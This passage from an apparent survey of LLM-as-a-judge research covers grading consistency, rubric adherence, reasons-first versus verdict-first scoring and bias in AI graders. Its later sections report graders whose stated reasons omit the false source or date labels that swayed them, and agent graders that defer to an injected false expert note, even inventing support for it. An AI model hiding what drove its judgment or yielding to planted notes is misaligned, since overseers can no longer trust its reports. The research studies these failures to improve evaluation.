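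Human scores also vary when the comment stays the same. For *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) collected 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. Six assessors scored them out of 10 on nine criteria and could add comments. One assessor wrote "Decent number of citations" three times and gave a 6, a 7 and an 8. The comment is short, so the assessor may well have seen differences without mentioning them. Repeated comments usually came with scores within a point of each other. Another assessor accidentally marked the same essay twice, four days apart, and gave identical scores on five criteria and scores one point apart on the other four. A one-point difference on a 10-point scale is therefore ordinary, but Gemini's 9-point error on the trigonometry answer is far larger.

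In the same study, the number of problems a model listed was only loosely tied to the score it gave. When GPT-4o assessed all nine criteria in one reply, each comment identified 2.1 problems on average. When it received a separate request for each criterion, that rose to 6.1, yet its average score across the criteria also rose slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 2.4 problems to 8.2, and its average score rose from 5.5 to 5.8.

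The models had to give the score before the comment, so the extra problems they listed could not lower it. Within a single method, comments that listed more problems tended to come with lower scores. For GPT-4o's all-in-one replies, the correlation was −0.48, about the same as for two of the human assessors. A long list of problems is therefore some evidence of a low score among replies to the same prompt, but very little when comparing replies to different prompts.

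### How much of the verdict the criteria explain

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how often a grader's overall verdict departs from its own assessment of the parts, which individual cases can't show. The study used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a grader compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. The grader rated the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. All six ratings used a five-step scale from strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to strong preference for the other.

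The researchers then looked for the formula that best predicts a grader's overall score from its five criterion scores:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall score in judgment $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part that the formula fails to predict. The weights are the ones that make the squared errors as small as possible, and the quality of the fit is

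$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted overall score and $\bar{o}$ is the average one. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the criterion scores predict every overall score exactly. An $R^2$ of 0 means that they predict no better than guessing the average each time. Feuer and colleagues call this measure schematic adherence, and the remainder, $1 - R^2$, is the unexplained variance.

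An invented example with one criterion and four judgments shows the calculation. The best-fitting formula is 0.6 + 0.8 × correctness.

| Correctness | Overall score | Predicted overall score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.36 |

The squared errors add up to 3.6. The overall scores average 3, and their squared distances from that average add up to 10. $R^2$ is therefore 1 − 3.6/10, or 0.64, which leaves 36% of the variance unexplained.

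The real graders varied enormously:

| Grader | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures already allow for a more flexible formula that includes squares and products of the criterion scores. That formula reduced the unexplained variance by less than 4 percentage points for every grader.

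Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular graders fail to apply rubrics as instructed. But the instructions told the grader to think about how much each criterion should count for each kind of question, and set no fixed weights, so a grader that followed them would not use one formula throughout.

For example, suppose that half the questions ask for code and half for stories, and that a grader is told to use its correctness score as the overall score for code and its style score as the overall score for stories. Each criterion score is either 2 or 4, and all combinations are equally common. The best single formula gives the two criteria equal weight. It predicts the overall score perfectly when the two scores match, but when they differ it predicts 3, and the actual score is 2 or 4. $R^2$ is therefore 0.5, so half the variance counts as unexplained even though the grader followed its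 instructions exactly.

The objection weakens if the criteria tend to rise and fall together, because the choice of weights then makes little difference. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If the correlations are that strong across individual judgments, and not just across the models' average scores, the code-and-stories grader would leave only about 3.5% of the variance unexplained. Fitting separate weights for each type of question would be a better test. The paper defines such weights, but its headline figures use one formula for all questions.

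Failed parsing can also lower $R^2$. When the software couldn't extract a rating from the grader's output, it recorded "no preference". Suppose a grader's overall scores follow its criterion scores perfectly and average to a tie, but the software loses some overall scores at random and keeps all the criterion scores. The unexplained share of the variance then equals the share of overall scores lost. Under these assumptions, parsing failures alone would have to remove about nine in ten of DeepSeek's overall scores to produce its lowest $R^2$. If the software lost all six ratings together, it would record six ties, which agree with one another and so wouldn't worsen the fit.

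Random variation in the verdicts also matters. The criterion ratings aren't very stable either. When graders rated one criterion at a time, the scores changed a great deal, although the ranking of models stayed the same.

GPT-4o-mini's result suggests that a single formula can fit this task reasonably well, so domain weighting probably doesn't explain most of DeepSeek's 90%. The rest could be noise, parsing failures or overall verdicts with little connection to the criteria, and $R^2$ can't distinguish between them. All four models are also old.

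The mismatch nearly disappears when the benchmark combines the verdicts into a ranking. For the models' final ratings, $R^2$ was 0.998. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. A more charitable explanation is that random errors cancel out over 500 questions, as expected, and that five weights can easily fit a short list of models. A grader with erratic individual verdicts might therefore rank models sensibly, but that doesn't help someone who uses the verdicts one at a time, as in training or in checking a single answer.

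### Scores that conflict with choices

Scoring can also lose distinctions the grader has made, so the scores can conflict with the grader's own choice when it compares two answers directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of these conflicts to coarse scales. On a scale from 1 to 5, two answers of noticeably different quality may both have to get a 4.

The test used 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The grader scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5, then compared the two in both orders. If swapping the order changed the choice, the comparison counted as a tie. A pair was in conflict if the scores and the comparison disagreed about which answer was better, or if only one of them produced a tie. With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, 23.32% of pairs were in conflict.

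The remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and answer B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, so they tie. The weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6, so A ranks higher.

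*TrustJudge* asks for a score on a finer scale, such as 100 points, takes the weighted average and converts it back to the original range:

$$S = c \sum_{s} s \, P(s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of score $s$ on the finer scale, adjusted so that the probabilities add up to 1, and $c$ is the conversion factor. For direct comparisons, one version of the method adds the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) over both orders and picks the outcome with the largest total.

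With these changes, Llama's conflicts fell from 23.32% to 14.89% of pairs. Inconsistencies among the comparisons, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 15.22% to 4.40%.

Part of the first improvement may be automatic, because two equal scores conflict with any comparison that picks a winner, and finer scores are rarely equal. Breaking those ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts without adding any information about quality, though it would create new ones wherever the comparison was a tie. Accuracy is therefore a better test. The share of direct comparisons that matched the human-checked result rose by 1.19 to 6.85 percentage points, depending on the model's size. That supports the new comparison method more than it supports the finer scores.

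A finer scale also helps only if the grader uses it. In the Thai bar study, Claude Haiku 4.5 could score in half-point steps from 0 to 10, yet all 15 of its scores were either 3.5 or 7.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that its justifications were coherent legal analyses. Weighted averages might recover some of the lost distinctions in a case like this, provided the model's probabilities differ between essays.

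The gap between 11 and 2 on the trigonometry answer came from a rule about carrying errors forward, so no amount of precision would have closed it. Someone has to put such rules in the marking scheme. A rubric of true-or-false items with fixed weights goes further, because the grader no longer decides how many points each item is worth. In the warfarin example, the bleeding warning is worth 5 points however important the grader thinks it is. A weighted item such as "cites Section 1023/1" would also have prevented the bar examiners' argument, but only if whoever wrote the rubric had foreseen the omission and decided how many points it should lose.

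## Grading with reasons first, reasons last, or no reasons

A rubric can set how much each item is worth, but the grader still has to decide whether an answer satisfies each one. Developers choose whether the grader writes its reasons before that decision, after it, or not at all, usually by changing a line or two of the prompt. Reasons written before the verdict can make it better or worse. Reasons written afterward can't affect the verdict, although asking for them in the prompt still can, as the code-review experiments showed.

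### One rationale out of many

A grader that reasons first works in two steps. It writes one of the many rationales it might have written, then gives a verdict that depends on that rationale. If $x$ is the grader's input, $r$ a possible rationale and $v$ a verdict, the overall probability of the verdict is

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, r)$$

In rationale-conditioned scoring, the chance of a verdict is a sum over every rationale the grader could write. Each term is the chance of writing a particular rationale multiplied by the chance of giving the verdict after it. Nobody can list every possible rationale, so in practice the grader usually samples one and leaves out the other terms.

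Suppose the chatbot's reply to the man on warfarin adds "check with a pharmacist before combining medicines" but still doesn't mention bleeding, so the correct verdict on the bleeding warning is "false". The grader might write either of two kinds of rationale.

| Rationale | Chance of writing it | Chance of "true" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply never mentions bleeding | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
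| The general caution implies the warning | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The products add up to a 0.34 probability of "true", so across all its rationales the grader favors "false" by about two to one. But in three runs out of ten it writes that the caution implies the warning, and then it has a 90% chance of outputting "true". Someone who sees only one such run can't tell that most of the grader's rationales would have led to the opposite verdict.

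Sampling several rationales and averaging the probabilities recovers much of what a single sample loses:

$$P(v \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(v \mid x, r_k)$$

If the grader takes the more likely verdict, a single rationale leads to the wrong answer 30% of the time. Averaging over five rationales leads to the wrong answer only when the grader accepts the caution as a warning in at least three of them, which happens 16% of the time. With fifteen rationales, the error rate falls to 5%. But averaging only recovers the grader's majority view. If the grader made this mistake in 70% of its rationales, averaging over five would raise the error rate from 70% to 84%.

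Two papers from 2024 applied this idea to reward modeling. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner and colleagues trained a reward model to write a critique of an answer, then score the answer with the critique as part of its input. In *Generative Verifiers*, Lunjun Zhang and colleagues trained a model to say whether a solution was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. One version wrote out its check of the solution first and averaged that probability over several attempts.

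### What a rationale does to the range of scores

The probabilities that a grader assigns to the possible scores show how undecided it is. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how writing a brief explanation first affects these probabilities. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models, with scores from 1 to 9.

The range of likely scores always narrowed. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the average standard deviation was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Some narrowing is what the formula would lead us to expect, because the total variance of the verdict has two parts:

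$$\mathrm{Var}(V \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid x, r)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[V \mid x, r]\big)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after the grader has written a rationale, and the second is the disagreement between rationales. In the warfarin example, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, the total uncertainty is 0.224, of which 0.134, or 60%, is disagreement between rationales. A grader that has settled on one rationale no longer shows that part.

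Narrowing would be good if the rationale were reliably right. The table shows how often each grader preferred the better answer on RewardBench. Every figure uses the probability-weighted average of the possible verdicts, which beat the single most likely verdict in 92 of the study's 120 comparisons.

| Grader | Scoring answers separately, with reasons | Without reasons | Choosing between two answers, with reasons | Without reasons |
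|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Reasoning made the three small models less accurate when they scored answers separately, but more accurate when they chose between two answers directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers at once is hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information about the model's uncertainty. Prometheus did no better than chance when it had to choose without reasoning first.

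The accuracy lost to reasoning also depends on how the score is taken from the grader's output. In separate scoring, removing the explanation raised accuracy by a mean of 6.5 points when the score was the weighted average, but by only 1.4 points when it was the most likely score. Most teams record only the most likely score, so they have less to gain from dropping the reasons.

In these results, the model wrote a single rationale by always choosing the most likely next word. Wang and colleagues didn't test averaging over several rationales. They also used one reasoning prompt in each setting, and the models are now old.

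A model that has to answer immediately doesn't compute the sum over rationales internally. Its probabilities may reflect a rough impression that writing out the reasons would have corrected. Whether reasons help therefore depends on how inaccurate that impression is, which varies greatly between tasks.

### Reasons first in hardware review

A reviewer's first impression of whether computer code meets its specification is often poor. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review short modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The test has 114 pairs of modules, each with one correct module and one buggy one, as confirmed by simulation. Most of the bugs are real mistakes made by code-writing models. The reviewing model sees one module at a time and, under the default prompt, gives a verdict, then a confidence, then a short reason.

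As in the Python study, the models rejected too much. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. The alternative prompt put the reason first and told the model to trace the circuit's signals and timing step by step. With this prompt, three models that normally gave short answers improved by 11 to 16 points.

That prompt changed two things at once, so Mahmud also tested each change alone on those three models. The table gives their accuracy.

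| Grader | Verdict first | Verdict first, told to trace | Reasons first | Reasons first, told to trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 67.1% | 77.6% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.9% | 68.9% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.9% | 80.7% | 85.1% | 90.4% |

Putting the reason first, without any instruction to trace, raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. The instruction alone roughly tripled the length of the replies and lowered accuracy by about a point, because the model did the tracing after it had answered. Together the two changes added 13 points. These results are good evidence that the order itself matters, although Mahmud picked the three models that had gained most, so the average for other models would be lower. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gained less than a point.

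Despite the gain in overall accuracy, both models missed more bugs when they gave reasons first. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. For GPT-4.1 mini, that share rose from 2.6% to 14%. The reasons-first version of GPT-4.1 mini could be the worse reviewer for a team that worries more about missed bugs than false alarms.

Giving the reasons first also removed some contradictions between verdict and reasoning. In 15 of the 2,736 verdict-first replies, the model gave a verdict, worked through the logic and concluded the opposite. For example, Gemma passed a module that should have output 1 when its two inputs matched, then explained that the module did the reverse and was buggy. With the reasons first, the models judged all 15 modules correctly.

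### Asking several times

In the same study, voting over repeated samples did not improve accuracy. Three models each judged every module five times, and the majority verdict was at best as accurate as a single judgment and at worst 1.3 points less accurate. GPT-5.4 was right all five times on 184 of the 228 modules and wrong all five times on 28, which left 16 where a vote could change the result.

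However, this result provides little evidence about averaging over rationales. The samples seem to have used the verdict-first prompt, since GPT-5.4's average accuracy across them (84.0%) is close to its verdict-first result (83.8%) and well below its reasons-first result (88.6%). GPT-5.4 did no hidden reasoning in these tests, so no rationale preceded any of its five verdicts.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is a better test because it does hidden reasoning before answering. Voting left its accuracy at 93.4%, and it got nine modules wrong all five times. On those nine, most of its reasoning probably led to the same mistake, as in the version of the warfarin example where averaging makes the result worse.

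### The opposite result in rubric grading

Zhang and colleagues found that grading worked better when the reasons came after the verdict. They compared three formats for grading rubric items: critique then verdict (the HealthBench order), verdict then critique, and verdict only. They tested each format with two graders, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, by using the grades to train two small policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters.

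The training questions came from medicine (about 17,000) and science (about 16,000), and each policy wrote eight answers per question for GRPO to compare. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the trained policies' answers on two test sets in each subject. Two policies, two graders and four test sets make 16 comparisons.

Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of the 16 comparisons, including two ties. It did so in all eight comparisons using Qwen2.5-3B but in only four of the eight using GPT-OSS-20B. The reported test scores, averaged as percentages of the available marks, show how much the grader matters.

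| Grader used in training | Critique then verdict | Verdict only | Verdict then critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.1 | 34.9 | 35.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.2 | 35.0 | 35.3 |

Moving the critique to the end added 1.8 points with Qwen2.5-3B but made almost no difference with GPT-OSS-20B. Many of the individual gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The count of 12 out of 16 therefore reflects a modest effect in one small grader.

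Results from a larger policy give even less support for putting the verdict first. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a grader of the same size. Putting the verdict before the critique raised scores on three of four test sets by less than a point each, but lowered the score on the fourth by 3.5 points, so the average was slightly worse. Each figure is the best score a policy reached at any checkpoint, which makes it noisier than an average over runs.

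Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weak grader, and that putting the verdict first prevents this. That may be part of the explanation, but if it were all of it, asking for only a verdict should have worked equally well. With Qwen2.5-3B, it did one point worse than putting the verdict first. The difference could be due to chance, or the request for a critique could have changed the verdicts, as it did in Python review.

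### More consistent, and more generous

The team also measured the accuracy of the verdicts, using answers saved during training. They treated the majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the correct verdict. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate format in five of the eight combinations of grader, policy and subject.

It also made different kinds of errors. It gave credit more often than critique then verdict did, both when the reference labels gave credit and when they did not. A policy trained on such a grader is rewarded more often for both good and bad answers.

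In seven of eight settings, GPT-OSS-120B, acting as auditor, found that critiques supported their verdicts more often when the verdict came first. A model that has already output "false" only has to give a reason for it, whereas a model that writes its critique first may produce something hedged or vague, which this auditor had to mark as inconsistent. The higher consistency could therefore arise entirely because it is easier to match an explanation to a known verdict, even if the verdicts are no better founded.

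The hardware study's 15 contradictions all came from verdict-first replies, which seems to conflict with this. The difference is probably that explaining a hardware verdict involves tracing a circuit, which can reveal that the verdict was wrong. A sentence about whether a reply mentions bleeding rarely reveals anything new.

The most stable format differed between two tests. Asking the grader for only a verdict produced the highest agreement when grading was repeated. Asking for a verdict and then a critique was the most stable in seven of eight settings when the researchers varied the standard of evidence. They told the grader to be strict, gave it no extra instruction, or told it to accept reasonable implications.

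Most of these results depend on the judgment of one model, GPT-OSS-120B. It helped set the reference verdicts, audited the critiques and graded the final policies, and it comes from the same family as one of the two graders. A tendency of that model, such as leniency toward implied content, could be mistaken for accuracy, consistency and a better policy at once, and the study has no human labels that would reveal the mistake.

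### Finer scores and grouped items

The same study also found that scoring each item from 0 to 10 trained a better policy than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. Here the stronger grader benefited more. The 0-to-10 scores did better in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B and in three of eight with Qwen2.5-3B.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to fewer tied rewards. When all eight answers in a group earn the same reward, GRPO has no differences to learn from. The finer scores reduced ties between answers in all eight settings and the number of fully tied groups in seven. But the scores matched their explanations less often than true-or-false verdicts did in seven of the eight settings. GPT-OSS-20B's scores were also less accurate.

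The prompt for 0-to-10 scores listed the score before the explanation, while the true-or-false prompt listed the explanation first, so the comparison changed both order and scale. The change in order can't account for much of GPT-OSS-20B's gain of about 1.1 points, since order alone hardly affected its policies. The accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because a score one point off counts as 90% correct while a wrong true-or-false verdict counts as entirely wrong.

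With Qwen2.5-3B as the grader, verdict-first grading produced more ties than critique-first grading in every setting and still trained better policies, so fewer ties can't explain its benefit. In one setting with GPT-OSS-20B, verdict-only grading gave 39% of groups a uniform reward, against 6% for critique-first grading, with no loss in the policy's medical scores. Either ties matter less than the theory suggests, or something else offset their effect.

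Grading all of a rubric's items in one call saves money but usually gave worse results. It trained the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons and lowered accuracy in 7 of 8 settings. The grader conditions each verdict on its explanations and verdicts for earlier items, as well as its reasons for the current one. Qwen2.5-3B graded more leniently throughout the list, especially in the early and middle parts, and its critiques supported its verdicts much less often. On science questions for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the share of groups with a uniform reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. GPT-OSS-20B's grading changed much less.

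A grader's reasons can also be useful apart from its verdict. In another experiment, the grader read an answer and its rubric, picked one to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight, and then wrote advice without access to the rubric. One revision based on that advice raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Some of this gain may come from hints about what the final marking would reward, because the grader had the rubric when it picked the improvements.

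### Graders that think before answering

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, using the same prompts in both modes. The models chose between the two answers in each RewardBench pair and saw each pair in both orders. The table shows accuracy without thinking, then with it.

| Grader | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
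|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Thinking never lowered accuracy, but the gains ranged from almost nothing to 21 points. They were largest on reasoning questions, where the grader has to check mathematics or code. For the 4B model, thinking used less than twice the computation on average. Seven worked examples in the prompt used about eight times as much and helped less than half as much. Combining three non-thinking judgments tripled the computation and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

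On safety questions, a written rubric helped more than thinking. The 4B model reached 95.3% accuracy with only a rubric and 87.7% with only thinking. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety grading means applying a policy, which the rubric spells out. On reasoning questions, the rubric raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points, because a grader that knows what to look for still has to do the calculation.

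More thinking also makes comparisons more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measured how often a grader changed its preference when the answers swapped places, and how many preferences would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. GPT-OSS-120B improved slightly on both measures as its reasoning setting went from low to high.

The problem shrank more when the researchers had graders write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. Reversals after a swap fell by 16.1%, and the changes needed for a coherent ranking fell by 11.0%. In terms of the formula, a grader that reasons afresh about each pair draws a new rationale every time, so it may reward detail in one comparison and brevity in the next. The shared rubric holds part of the rationale fixed. This makes the grader more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since a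 bad rubric would produce the same mistake in every comparison.

### Why the results differ

Reasoning first can make the grader's overall view better than its immediate guess, but it also adds error because the verdict then depends on one rationale. Which effect is larger depends on the task. GPT-4.1's immediate guesses about Verilog were wrong on more than half of the correct modules, so even one imperfect rationale was a great improvement. Many rubric items only require the grader to find a statement in the answer, and the rubric already specifies what to look for. Reasoning helps less on these items, but a bad rationale can do just as much harm.

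Weak reasoning makes the harm more likely, which fits Qwen2.5-3B's results. Small size can't fully explain them, though, because the 0.6B model in the thinking study gained 19 points on reasoning questions. Qwen's developers trained that model to reason at length, so it can correct a mistake before giving its verdict. Qwen2.5-3B wrote a short explanation, and the first sentence may have committed it to an answer.

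Hidden reasoning probably explains why order made so little difference to GPT-OSS-20B. Models in that family normally reason before replying, and Zhang and colleagues mention turning thinking off only for the experiments that used a grader without training it. If GPT-OSS-20B was thinking during the training experiments, it reasoned before giving its verdict in all three formats, whether or not it also wrote a visible critique. The hardware study also fits this explanation, since its GPT-OSS-120B reviewer scored 91.7% with the verdict first and 90.4% with the reasons first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

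A model without a hidden reasoning stage can also reason before giving its verdict, by ignoring the format. In the hardware study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began about two thirds of its verdict-first replies with prose reasoning, although each reply was supposed to contain only the record. Moving the reason field to the front changed its accuracy by 0.4 points.

Verdict-first graders rejected too many modules in hardware review and were more generous than critique-first graders on rubric items. In both cases, a grader that answers immediately may fall back on the usual answer for that kind of question, which is "buggy" for a suspect piece of code and "true" for a rubric item. Reasoning first weakens both habits, but whether that helps depends on how often the usual answer is right.

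None of these studies used the same grader and items to compare an immediate verdict, a verdict after one rationale, and an average of verdicts over several rationales. That experiment would show how much reasoning helps and how much relying on a single sample hurts. Without it, a team can test each format on a few hundred answers whose correct verdicts it knows, counting wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately. Judged by overall accuracy alone, the reasons-first version of GPT-4.1 mini would have looked better, even though it missed five times as many bugs.

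## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, but they may not. GPT-4 praised whichever business-etiquette answer came first, and its reasons fit its verdict in both orders, so a check for contradictions would have found nothing wrong.

People may want a rationale to have helped produce the verdict, or they may want it to identify whatever produced it. A rationale written after the verdict can do only the second. One written beforehand might strongly influence the verdict and still leave out an irrelevant detail that shaped the rationale itself.

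Researchers test whether a rationale gives the real causes of a verdict by changing something irrelevant in the input, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the alteration. Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran this test on question answering in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), for example by supplying worked examples whose correct answer was always the same letter. When these changes pushed the models towards an answer, their reasoning justified that answer without mentioning the change.

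To find out whether a rationale helps produce the verdict, researchers cut, edit or replace it and see whether the verdict changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). These tests suit only graders that write their reasoning before their verdict.

### Labels that change the verdict

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) attached false labels to the answers that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were comparing. It used 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The labels gave each answer a source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown) or a date (1950 or 2025). Each grader saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. A grader that ignored the labels would choose the first answer equally often both times.

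| Grader and task | Labels compared | First answer chosen when it has the first label | When it has the second label | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 2025 and 1950 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | 2025 and 1950 | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | 2025 and 1950 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 2025 and 1950 | 77% | 73% | 4 points |
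| GPT-4o, factual answers | Expert and unknown | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Human and language model | 83% | 61% | 22 points |

Not one rationale mentioned a label. The graders explained their choices by clarity, fluency or completeness.

The paper defines its measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but its figures are net changes in how often the grader chose the first answer. A net shift of 30 points over 100 pairs means at least 30 verdicts changed, and more if some changed in the opposite direction. The 4-point shift could come from as few as four pairs, which is too few to mean much.

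Some of these shifts may also be reasonable. A scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date, and a grader that can't check an answer might sensibly rely on an expert. Failing to mention these factors is harder to defend, since a grader with a good reason to use the date could have given it. But the prompt may have encouraged the omission by asking for a brief explanation of why the chosen answer was better, which invites comments on the answer's own qualities.

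A larger follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six graders and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are some of its more striking results:

| Grader and task | Labels compared | Net shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, factual answers | 2025 and 1950 | 37 points | 0% |
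| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | 2025 and 1950 | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | 2025 and 1950 | 32 points | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 2025 and 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, stories | Educated and uneducated | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | Black and white | 0 points | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | Black and white | −3 points | 46% |

The title is too strong, because Gemma and Qwen mentioned the dates in about half of their rationales for factual answers. Mentioning the dates didn't stop them from being swayed. With the ethnicity labels, the same two graders often mentioned a label that had almost no net effect on their choices. Whether a rationale mentions a label is therefore weak evidence of whether the label influenced the verdict. The percentages also include rationales for verdicts that the labels didn't change. The percentage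 among changed verdicts would be more useful, except where the overall rate is zero.

Hidden reasoning can also leave out what influenced a verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Over Content* that a sentence about what a verdict would mean for the graded model shifted verdicts by up to 9.8 points, and a keyword search of 4,560 reasoning traces from one grader found no mention of it. Thinking may still weaken such influences. When Jayarao and colleagues tested small graders for a bias towards wordy answers, average consistency was 83.5% with thinking on and 73.9% with it off.

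### A false note from an expert

Sometimes the influence is visible in the reasoning. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied graders that can run code, query databases and open files to check an AI agent's work. Each grader judged every task three times, and the majority decided the verdict. The researchers then added a false note claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion, and the grader judged the task three more times. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the grader and the type of task.

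In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The grader confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the work. With the note in its prompt, the grader again confirmed all 200 rows, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work.

A second model compared the runs with and without the note. In 67% to 75% of the cases where the note made a Claude grader's verdict wrong, the grader had investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. In other cases a grader invented support for the note, or stopped looking at the first sign that the note was right. The two open-weight graders' errors were spread across all three patterns. An auditor with the full record could probably catch many of the deferrals, because the grader's reasoning contradicts its verdict. Invented support would pass the audit because it matches the verdict.

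A note asserting that a fault was present influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more than one asking it to check for the fault. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of the same length. The grader seems to have treated the expert's claim as evidence, which would be sensible if it hadn't already checked the database itself.

### Fixing the evidence first

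One possible remedy is to make the grader commit to its evidence before it scores. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the grader compared two summaries that were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was much better than the other. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties.

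The labels presented one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older machine-learning method. The researchers also swapped these labels, or replaced them with placebo badges that carried no information. They compared three prompts:

- The ordinary prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation.
- The criteria prompt also told the grader to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
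- The evidence-first protocol had the grader write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, which it couldn't change later. It then scored each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the totals decided the verdict.

In the main test, the grader gave a verdict while the labels were swapped and then received the correct ones. It changed its verdict in 76% to 85% of cases under the ordinary prompt, 76% to 82% under the criteria prompt, and 5% to 22% under the evidence-first protocol.

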